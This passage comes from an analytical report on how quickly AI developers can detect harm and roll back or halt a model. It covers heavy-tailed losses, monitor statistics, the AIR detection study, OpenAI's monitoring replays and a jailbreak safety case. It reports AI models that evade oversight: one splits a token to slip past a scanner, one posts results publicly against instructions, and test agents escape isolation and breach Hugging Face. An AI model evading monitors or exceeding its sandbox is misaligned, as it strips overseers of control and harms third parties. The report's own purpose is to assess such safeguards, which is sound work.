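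AI developers are unlikely to have 100 comparable rollbacks to study. With only a dozen incidents, a drop in mean stopping time from five days to four is very little evidence that a new alerting system helped. A drop from five days to an hour would be much more convincing.

### When a few incidents carry most of the harm

Harm is heavy-tailed when incident sizes vary so widely that a few incidents account for much of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law, in which the chance that an incident exceeds size x is

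P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is now the smallest size the model covers and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, incidents at least ten times as large are about 16 times as rare. As long as α is above 1, the largest fraction q of incidents carries an expected share of q^(1 − 1/α) of the harm. With α at 1.2, the top 1% of incidents carry 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%.

Suppose a developer has good evidence that rollback prevents 90% of the harm from all but the most harmful 1% of incidents. The remaining 99% cause 54% of total harm. Rollback then prevents 48% of total harm if it prevents none of the harm from the top 1%, and 95% if it prevents all of it. More data on the remaining 99% cannot narrow that range, and data on the top 1% are scarce. A record of 50 incidents has a 60% chance of containing none from the top 1%.

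Cyber losses are probably the closest well-studied analogue to AI losses, and their tails may be even heavier. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. Their best fit implies a tail exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Because it also does ten times the damage, each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the one before. The mean loss is therefore infinite, as it is for any Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less.

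Other papers report similar results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that their distributions generally had infinite means, regardless of business sector.

If an infinite mean is taken literally, rollback credit is meaningless because its denominator, E[H(L)], is infinite. Real losses have some ceiling, so modelers often cut the distribution off at an assumed maximum. The credit is then well defined, but it depends heavily on that maximum, which nobody has observed. With an exponent of 0.74, raising a high ceiling tenfold raises expected harm by about 80%, and the entire increase comes from incidents larger than any on record.

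There are good reasons not to take the power-law fit literally. Henderson and his co-authors measured size by the number of victims, weighted by year, not by money lost. A lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted their data about as well as a power law. They forecast an event 100 times the largest in their data about every 206 years, but with a standard deviation of 621 years. They also suspect that a pure power law is too pessimistic because people react to attacks. As word of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached began switching off their own computers. This kind of withdrawal by potential victims would make very large events less likely.

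Whether the tail is lognormal or Pareto, though, makes less difference for rollback than one might expect. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) collected publicly reported losses from security incidents between 2015 and 2024. The median was $603,000, the 95th percentile $32 million and the mean $14 million, about 23 times the median. A lognormal curve fitted to that median and 95th percentile puts roughly half of all losses in the largest 1% of incidents, much as the Pareto example does. Cyentia's figures are also limited, because they rely on public reports and mostly leave out indirect losses.

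Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity on ordinal scales for ten kinds of harm. Ordinal ratings rank incidents but don't show how many minor incidents add up to a severe one, so nobody can calculate a tail exponent or a harm-weighted credit from them. Insurers can't supply the estimate yet either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claim histories for AI agents do not exist, and *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no way to calibrate AI catastrophe models except by analogy with events such as cloud outages.

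Losses from AI incidents show signs of becoming more heavy-tailed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report an estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the worst cases seem to have become more serious. In 2022 the notable case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were bringing wrongful-death suits. Trout and colleagues warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done about the extremes. A developer's record of ordinary incidents could then improve every year while more of the expected harm came from extreme incidents that the record doesn't contain.

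### Harm that nobody detects

A developer can roll back only what somebody notices. Let p be the share of expected harm that escapes monitoring until the horizon, and let c be the harm-weighted credit on the rest. Then

credit = (1 − p)·c

and the credit can never exceed 1 − p, however quickly the developer reacts to what it sees. If p is 30% and c is 95%, the credit is 66.5%. Raising c to 99% through a faster response would add less than three points, whereas halving p would add about 14.

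An average detection delay leaves out harm from undetected incidents, because the log includes only incidents that somebody found. A developer with poor monitoring may even have a shorter average delay if it detects only obvious problems, which are found quickly. Better monitoring would also catch subtler problems after longer delays, so the average could rise while the harm fell.

Public databases can't supply p either. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AI harms are so underreported that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents. A developer may know of harms that never reached a public database, but it can't list the ones it missed.

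Comparing two separate detection methods is one way to estimate how many incidents were missed. Suppose automated monitoring finds 40 incidents, user complaints reveal 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Monitoring caught two thirds of the incidents that users complained about. If the two methods are independent, it also caught about two thirds of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. The two methods found 50 between them, so about ten went unnoticed. The estimate doesn't measure harm, and those ten incidents could account for most of it. The estimate is also too low if both methods tend to miss the same incidents, as they would if a model gave harmful advice that neither the monitor nor the user recognized as wrong.

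A shared blind spot matters most when a developer relies on one monitor to back up another. If two monitors each miss 10% of the harm independently, together they miss 1%, and rollback can be credited with preventing up to 99%. If they miss the same 10%, the second monitor adds nothing and the limit stays at 90%.

An expected value does not show how likely rollback is to fail for several hazards at once. Suppose three hazards would each do 100 units of harm, and rollback would cut each to 5 units unless the monitoring has a blind spot, which has a 10% chance of happening for each hazard. The expected residual harm is 14.5 units per hazard, or 43.5 in total, so rollback is credited with preventing 85.5% of the harm. These figures are the same whether or not the blind spots are related. But the chance that all 300 units of harm occur is one in a thousand if each hazard has its own monitor and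 the monitors fail independently, and one in ten if all three hazards rely on a single monitor.

Insurers face much the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that when a widely used model fails, every insured company that relies on it has a claim at once, so an insurer can't treat the losses as independent. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. If developers use the same few models to monitor their systems, a method of evading one monitor may work against many others.

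### What to calculate instead

Developers can avoid most of these errors by estimating credit separately for each hazard class (a group of harms that build up at a similar rate and that the same monitoring would catch). The overall credit is then the sum of the class credits, each weighted by its share of expected harm. Losses can vary widely by type of incident. In Cyentia's latest data, the median loss is $3.2 million for ransomware but less than $7,000 for accidental disclosures and insider misuse, so an average across the two wouldn't represent the typical loss for either.

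Treating fast and slow incidents separately also shows where an improvement would prevent the most harm. In the example of the 100 incidents, a perfect response to the slow ones would prevent another 4.75 units of harm, while raising the credit for the fast ones from 5% to 10% would prevent another 25. Yet the first change would raise the average credit from 90.5% to 95.25%, and the second would raise it only to 90.75%.

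An estimate should include an upper quantile of the stopping time as well as the mean. When one stop in ten takes 41 days, the mean is five days but the 95th percentile is 41, and a reviewer who sees that figure will ask what happened. Discarding such a case as an outlier is also a mistake, and Brooker objects to trimmed means because they do this. In the growing example, dropping the 41-day stop would cut the expected residual harm from 5.79 units to 0.10.

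However, upper quantiles are hard to measure. A developer needs 59 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that took longer to stop than the true 95th percentile. *Measuring Incident Duration* notes that in Davidovič's simulations, the 95th percentile was no better than the mean at revealing a 10% improvement. A developer with only a dozen incidents would do better to ask what could make a stop take weeks, and estimate how likely that is, than to calculate a percentile from them.

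Any percentage should appear with the residual harm in absolute units, because similarly high percentages can correspond to very different amounts of harm. Harm that doubles every seven days comes to about 7,400 units over a 90-day horizon. The credit for the developer with the occasional 41-day stop is then 99.92%, and the credit calculated from the mean is 99.99%. The residual harm is nine times as large in the first case as in the second.

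Some harms are hard to measure in any unit. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend quantitative estimates where modeling is possible, but they single out loss of control over an AI system as a risk whose severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. They suggest using representative scenarios for such cases. For rollback, an analyst would assess whether the developer could stop the system in time in each scenario, without estimating the percentage of harm prevented.

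Most AI harms are small and frequent, and averages work well for those. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who suffers minor harm after following a model's faulty advice. If 10,000 unrelated incidents like this do about one unit of harm each, with a standard deviation of one unit, the total will be 10,000 units, give or take about 100. No single incident affects the total much, the harm-weighted credit will be close to the simple average, and a few hundred cases are enough to estimate it.

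The same paper lists another kind of accident, in which an AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. A developer whose product could both give faulty answers and cause shutdowns needs a separate class for the shutdowns, since data on faulty answers can't show how well rollback would work against shutdowns. The small harms also have to be unrelated to one another. If one flawed update gives 10,000 people bad advice, their harms begin with the same release and end with the same rollback, so the developer has 10,000 observations of the harm but only one of the stopping time.

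## How quickly harm can be detected and a system stopped

A team can't respond to harm until its monitor detects it, so a forecast of the stopping time starts with how much harm occurs before the monitor raises the alarm.

### Harmful events before the alarm

Suppose a monitor flags a share q of harmful events. Staff act after k flags, because any single flag may be a mistake. If the monitor is equally likely to catch each event, then on average

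harmful events by the k-th flag = k/q

If three flags are required and the monitor catches one event in five, this is 3/0.2 = 15 events. The table shows this monitor on two services, one with ten times the traffic of the other. Deciding and withdrawing take one more day on both services.

| | 5 harmful events a day | 50 harmful events a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the third flag | 3 days | About 7 hours |
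| Events by the third flag | 15 | 15 |
| Events while staff decide and withdraw | 5 | 50 |
| Total events | 20 | 65 |
| Credit over 90 days | 95.6% | 98.6% |

Heavier traffic triggers the alarm sooner but doesn't reduce the harm done before it. It also means that more harm occurs during each hour spent deciding on and carrying out the withdrawal. Rollback prevents a larger share of the harm at the larger service, even though more than three times as many harmful events get through, because the harm there without a rollback would have been ten times as large as at the smaller service.

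The two services should also spend their money differently, because the small one would gain more from better monitoring and the large one from faster decisions and withdrawal. A monitor that caught twice as many events would prevent 7.5 events on average at each service. Cutting the time spent on decision and withdrawal from a day to half a day would prevent 2.5 events at the small service and 25 at the large one.

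The third flag takes 15 events on average, but about one time in twenty it takes 30 or more. Acting on the first flag would cut the average to five events but cause more false alarms.

The formula is of little use for harms that happen only a few times. If a hazard would produce only three events, this monitor has a 51% chance of missing all of them. The formula also holds only if the monitor misses events at random. If the monitor always misses one kind of event, waiting for more events of that kind doesn't help, and the harm they cause counts toward the undetected harm that limits the credit.

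### What a clean record shows

When monitoring finds no harm, the result is more reassuring the more conversations were checked. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no harm in n conversations therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the true rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

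If reviewers find nothing harmful in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in a thousand. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 harmful ones daily. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, reviewers would need to check three million conversations and find no harm, and a small trial release may never produce that many.

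The rule assumes that the reviewers recognize every harmful conversation. If they catch only a fraction q of them, the bound becomes 3/(nq). If q is one in five, finding no harm in a thousand conversations is compatible with a harm rate as high as 1.5%.

### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Many warning signs, such as user complaints, also appear when nothing is wrong, so staff have to judge when a rise is more than chance. The mathematics of this problem is called sequential change detection. Its best-known method, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score. An observation raises the score if it is more likely under harmful behavior than under normal behavior and lowers it if it is less likely, in each case by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence.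 The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such method can be. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay, on average and in the worst case, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(G)/I

where G is the average time between false alarms when nothing is wrong, and I is the average amount that each observation adds to the score once the harmful behavior has begun. I is large when harmful and normal behavior are easy to tell apart. Page's method comes close to this limit.

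Suppose a service normally gets 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a faulty update raises the average to 110. For bell-shaped counts like these, I is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, which here is 1/2. If the developer tolerates one false alarm a year, the delay is ln(365)/0.5, or about 12 days. Tolerating only one a decade lengthens the delay to about 16 days. If the update instead raised the average to 120, the value of I would be 2, and the delay with one false alarm a year would be about three days.

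Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five days to the detection delay, while halving the fault's visible effect quadruples it. Developers can therefore usually speed up detection more by monitoring a signal that better separates harmful from normal behavior than by lowering the alarm threshold.

Ten times as much traffic would again shorten the delay without reducing the harm. The service would receive 1,000 complaints on a normal day, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the update would add 100 a day. The delay would fall to a little over a day, by which time about 118 extra complaints would have come in, the same number as on the smaller service after 12 days.

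The formula assumes that the change is sudden and that the developer knows what harmful behavior would look like in the data. A fault that worsens gradually is harder to separate from normal variation. If a model behaves normally in every respect that the monitor measures, I is zero and the monitor raises an alarm only by chance.

### AIR, a test of automated detection and repair

When an AI agent acts in steps, software can check for harm after each one. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built and tested such a system in *AIR*. After a step, the agent compares its surroundings with a written description of an incident, such as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. If they match, the agent follows written repair instructions, abandons its task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future.

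The researchers tested three types of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. A code agent wrote and ran programs, an embodied agent handled objects in a simulated home, and a computer-use agent worked in a web browser. Each received risky tasks, and the results cover only the tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| | Code agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
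| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 (22%) | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Time to check | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Time to contain and repair | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
| Time to write a blocking rule | 49.3 s | 94.0 s | 36.3 s |

The code agent's repair rate is only 22% because Xiao and colleagues treated repair as inapplicable in 18 of the 25 code categories, judging those incidents irreversible. Those categories contain 445 of the 567 incidents, and the agent repaired all of the other 122. The 22% may be too pessimistic, since some of the excluded incidents were flaws in new code, which a programmer could fix if nobody had used the code yet. But a sensitive file that the agent has posted online stays exposed even if the agent detects the leak quickly.

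Checking and repairing together took 17 to 38 seconds after the step ended. That is soon enough to delete a copied file before anyone opens it, or to switch off a television that the agent has poured coffee on. It is also soon enough to prevent a second harmful step, but not the first, and a single step deleted PocketOS's database. The code agent's tasks often took only one or two steps, so ending the task could prevent little further harm.

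When agents had to work out their own repairs instead of following prepared instructions, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the embodied agent and, among detected incidents, from 98% to 77% for the computer-use agent. The repairs also took about 30% longer. A developer whose rollback plan leaves the details to be decided during an incident would probably see a similar loss of speed and reliability.

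Of the code agent's 25 missed incidents, 19 involved biased code or code with no default case (the instruction for inputs that a program doesn't otherwise handle). Xiao and colleagues say the counts were low because the agent often failed to produce the intended flaw. The agent caught every incident in which it deleted, copied or posted sensitive files. If those incidents do the most damage, the detection rate weighted by harm is higher than 96%, though a subtle flaw in widely used software could do more harm than many deleted files.

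AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks for the embodied agent or 35 for the computer-use agent. By the rule of three, the true rates could still be as high as 6% and 9%. At 6%, an agent doing 1,000 safe tasks a day would needlessly abandon 60. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

The blocking rules worked well against repeated faults. In a sample of 100 code tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. All three rounds used the same tasks, so they tested whether the rules stop a fault from recurring. The time needed to write a rule is short enough that, if a developer copied each new rule to every agent at once, a fault of this kind could continue for only a minute or two after its first detection.

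### Replays of real incidents

AIR's incidents came from benchmarks. OpenAI has tested its monitoring on its own models' real actions, but has published much less about the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which kept looking for ways around restrictions during limited use inside the company. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token (a string of characters that works like a password) and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, using steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

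OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the model's full sequence of steps and can pause a session. Reviewing the steps together raises I in the delay formula, because the sequence is easier to distinguish from normal work than any single step.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It didn't report a detection rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior in the replay. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out and had no effect. Rating severity by what happened would therefore understate how harmful the missed actions could have been.

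OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The rule of three could give an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention per session, but it requires the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not report.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later ran its upgraded monitors on a simulation of the incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff could have taken a full day to decide what to do and still have prevented the breach.

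The replay is good evidence that monitoring would have helped in this incident, but weaker evidence about the next one, because OpenAI already knew what its monitors had to find. It also compares monitoring with no monitoring at all, since the company's misalignment monitors weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's article on the replay, *OpenAI*. The replay measured the time to an alert, not the time to stop a run. In a live incident that September, a run continued for about two and a half hours because it did not stop automatically as expected, NDTV reports.

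### Response times by design

OpenAI's August 2026 targets are 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to clear it. Their most useful feature is that the activity stops by default if staff haven't cleared a highest-priority alert within the second 30 minutes. This limits the decision time, C, to 30 minutes, provided that people follow the rule.

Timing starts when monitoring detects the activity, so the interval between checks matters too. For its frontier training runs and internal coding agents, OpenAI runs a check whenever an agent finishes a turn or summarizes its earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving toward checks no more than 30 minutes apart. If harm begins just after one check and the next check detects it, the longest stopping time is just over an hour and a half: 30 minutes until the check, 30 until the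 alert, 30 for the decision and 35 seconds for the stop. If each check has a one in five chance of detecting the harm, detection takes five checks on average, and the average total is about three and a half hours.

A response time of an hour and a half would have been too slow in at least one of OpenAI's own cases. The long-running model was told to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the result publicly on GitHub. A response that began at the model's first attempt could have arrived as late as half an hour after the post. OpenAI closed the post quickly and the leak did little damage, but closing the post couldn't undo the leak because other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

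The 35-second limit comes from Control Room, the system for halting OpenAI's research jobs. Every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number before producing any output. Once Control Room receives a stop instruction, it denies the job's further requests, whatever the job's own code does. Raj explains that the delay comes from a cache, a short-term store of recent authorizations that the software uses instead of requesting a new one every time. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system breaks down, so a failure disrupts the company's work but doesn't leave a model running unchecked.

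OpenAI is trying to reduce its 35-second shutdown time to zero, which would shorten a 90-minute response by less than 1%. Letting a monitoring system stop a job automatically would save much more time, because it could remove most of the time spent deciding. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system can do this, depending on how serious the problem is. However, each false alarm would then interrupt a job before anyone could check it. That is tolerable for a research job, which staff can restart, but much less so for a model that hospitals rely on.

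Control Room's limit applies to the model's output, so W may be longer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a job's program may keep running after the model has been cut off. For example, a script the model had already started to copy files to another machine could keep running, and W would last until somebody stopped it. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those interventions were false alarms.

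A developer also can't assume the 35-second figure for a public product, because OpenAI uses separate systems to take down the models it serves to customers. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

### Harms that nobody has tested for

All of these tests used kinds of incident the testers already knew about. For AIR, the researchers wrote the detection rules by hand from each benchmark's risk descriptions. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell from 96% to 85% for the code agent and from 94% to 89% for the computer-use agent. GPT-5 still had examples of the risky tasks, which a developer facing a new kind of harm would not have. Xiao and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that could miss other dangerous objects. Other rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. A qualitatively different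 risk usually needed its own rule.

Another weakness of replays is that they can't show how a live model would react to the new monitor, and the model that split its token in two had already evaded a scanner. OpenAI's monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make hidden intentions less likely. If a future model did hide its intentions, a detection rate measured on models that didn't would be too high.

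OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which testers try to defeat the safeguards) and audits of current internal traffic, in addition to replays of old incidents. The audits are the most relevant to new harms because they cover behavior that nobody chose in advance, but they still depend on the auditors recognizing a harm.

Random sampling gives some protection when the first layer of a monitor misses a kind of harm. For much of its traffic, OpenAI begins with activation probes, detectors that take little compute and look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit, a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through goes on to the next layer anyway. Without this sample, a new kind of harm that the probes miss completely might never be flagged. Even with it, q, the chance that a harmful event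 is flagged, can't exceed 5% for that harm, so a team that waits for three flags should expect at least 60 harmful events first. If the later layers recognize only half of what reaches them, the figure is 120.

A high detection rate for familiar harms doesn't make up for a low rate for new ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a familiar kind of harm and 5% of a new one. Reaching the third flag takes about three harmful events for the familiar kind and 60 for the new one, an average of nearly 32. Calculating from the average detection rate of 50% would give only six. A developer should therefore estimate q, the probability of detecting each harmful event, separately for harms outside the test set. Since the tests can't supply that figure, it's reasonable to calculate the credit for rollback across a range of low values and see whether the safety argument still holds.

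Some methods don't require the developer to name the harm beforehand. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog argues that "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real-world use. It describes using AI to analyze users' reactions in conversations, since people often show that something has gone wrong before they realize it. This could shorten D for harms that leave users confused or frustrated. It would help much less with deliberate misuse, where the user is pleased with the answer and the victims are not in the conversation.

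## Response time in published AI risk models and safety arguments

Researchers and developers have published many ways to estimate the risk from an AI system, but few include the time a developer takes to respond. The fullest treatment is the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in which a hypothetical developer has one month to correct a deployment once the estimated risk starts to climb toward a threshold. They try to show that a month is short enough. A developer who wants to claim that rollback reduces risk would need a similar argument.

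### The one-month argument

The safety case covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who use an AI assistant to attempt some large-scale harm. The risk estimate has four inputs:

- the time-cost curve, p(t), which gives a novice's chance of success after spending time t on the attempt;
- the distribution of effort, f_T(t), which describes how long novices persist before they stop;
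- the expected number of attempts a year, a;
- the expected damage from each success, D.

The annual risk is then

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all the lengths of time that novices might spend. The developer works out R once with the assistant deployed and once without it, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (For the case without an assistant, the paper prints the curve for an assistant with no safeguards. This looks like a slip, since the definitions include a separate curve for novices with no assistant.)

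Safeguards lower the risk by costing novices time. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past them. Suppose r requests would take r/Q days of work on an unprotected assistant, where Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the curve without safeguards and p_post the curve with them. The novice reaches the same chance of success but reaches it later, and some novices will have given up by then.

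In an invented example, ten novices begin an attempt each month, and each persists for six months. Without AI, they would have no chance of success. With an assistant that has no safeguards, each month of work adds two percentage points to an attempt's chance of success, which reaches 12% after six months. Safeguards that make the work take ten times as long reduce that to 1.2%. The 120 attempts a year then produce an average of 1.44 successes instead of 14.4.

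Those figures hold only while the safeguards work. Many more people probe a model after its release than before, and one of them may find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as though it had no safeguards. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing. Its red team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, outsiders can earn a bounty for reporting them, and the developer retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on any that are found. If daily patching doesn't fix a problem, the developer has to use the month to build better safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

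Clymer and colleagues test whether correcting a deployment within a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards at a chosen moment. Novices start their attempts at random times. A novice partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keeps the chance of success built up so far, then progresses at the unprotected rate. Over many runs, the annualized risk climbs from a low plateau to a higher one. In the published example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who corrects the deployment within one month stays below it.

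The risk formula relies on six assumptions:

- novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt;
- a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time;
- the attempts are independent of one another;
- the assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time success takes;
- novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if there were no safeguards;
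- they make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

The simulation adds three:

- once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unprotected one;
- a novice's rate of progress depends only on the assistant and on the chance of success already reached;
- the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the first six assumptions are false but think that a developer can make all of them conservative. The last assumption about the jailbreak seems the least safe, because a method that spreads publicly could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. These newcomers would take months to finish, so they would barely affect the simulated risk at first, but they would keep any help they got before the correction.

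The paper describes its risk formula as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It also states that a response time of a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and it leaves such fast threats as an open question.

### What the three months measure

The simulation counts a success on the day an attempt ends and includes no correction by the developer. The three months are therefore the lag between novices receiving help and doing harm. They don't measure how much harm is already committed when a correction comes.

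In the invented example, 60 attempts by novices are under way at any time. Once the jailbreak appears, each attempt's chance of success rises by 2 percentage points a month instead of 0.2. The table compares the successes that occur each month with the successes that become committed that month. Committed successes are the sum of that month's increases in the 60 novices' chances of success.

| Time since the jailbreak | Successes occurring per month | Successes committed per month |
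|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Just after | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 1 month | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 months | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| 6 months | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If the threshold is 0.66 successes a month, the risk reaches it after three months, as in the published simulation. If the developer restores the safeguards after one month, the rate never comes near the threshold, because it stays at 0.30 for the next five months and then falls back. But the one-month failure still adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of success of each of 60 attempts, or 1.08 expected successes in total. Only 0.09 of these fall before the safeguards are restored, and restoring them does not prevent the remaining 0.99.

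In this example, harm is committed at a steady rate, so a correction after one month is credited with preventing 1 − 1/12, or 92%, of the harm committed over a 12-month horizon. Comparing the successes that had occurred by the correction with those that would have occurred within the year would give 99%.

The safety case still holds on its own terms, which require only that risk stay below a threshold. A year that includes the failure has 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52 expected successes, and the threshold works out at 7.92 a year. One month is still short enough because the annual total stays low, not because harm takes three months to appear. The difference matters if safeguards fail repeatedly, since six such failures in a year would bring the total up to the threshold. The simulation includes only one.

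The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. In the main claim, it begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, which leaves out the detection delay, D. A footnote defines the month as the time needed to notice the risk and reduce it, which is the whole stopping time, S. If a jailbreak circulated privately for two months before the red team found it, and the developer then took the full month to reduce the risk, S would be three months and the simulated risk would reach the threshold.

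How soon the risk reaches the threshold also depends on how long an attempt takes. If the novices in the example needed six days instead of six months, and everything else shrank in proportion, the risk would reach the threshold on the third day.

### Annual totals in SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has built more detailed models of AI misuse in cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the annual losses from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, and dropping combinations that were unrealistic, duplicated others or gave AI little to add.

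Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Suppose 200 groups each attack five times a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The annual loss is then $10 million. If AI raises the factors to 250 groups, six attempts, 14% and $110,000, the loss rises to $23.1 million, so AI has added $13.1 million.

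The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. Experts estimate the chance of each step given success in the one before. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, links the factors to an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. The experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

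In the estimation procedure, each expert makes an estimate alone, discusses it with the group and then revises it. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses, each making 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

The models showed added risk from the best AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. In the one scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

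Response time is not one of the four factors. If a victim removes an intruder early, the models reflect this only indirectly, through the probability of success or the damage. They do not reflect an AI developer's response at all, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI throughout the year. The estimate would therefore be the same whether the developer could withdraw its model in an hour or needed six months.

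Murray and colleagues deliberately chose a network without a time dimension because they were modeling a single year and had little data. Their paper on the method considers techniques that represent the time until a failure and the time until its repair, but these need parameters that researchers can rarely observe. Leaving out time is reasonable for estimating what AI adds to cybercrime, but the result can't be used to estimate how much harm a rollback would prevent.

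The cyber paper suggests an extra factor for the probability that attackers get access to the AI's capabilities, and a modeler could adapt this to rollback. If the developer withdrew the model after 30 days, a factor of 30/365 would cut the $13.1 million to about $1.1 million. This calculation assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the year, that attackers have no substitute for the withdrawn model, and that they get no lasting benefit from the 30 days of access. But malicious code that they wrote during those 30 days would keep working after the withdrawal.

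The models are more useful for estimating the harm over a year without a rollback, which is the denominator of the credit formula when L is one year. Any error in that estimate changes the residual harm by the same factor. Raising the credit from 90% to 95% halves the residual harm, which is a small change compared with a tenfold disagreement about the total. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when losses are heavy-tailed, because they ask experts about uncertainty in the average rather than the full range of outcomes.

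### Where other models put the response

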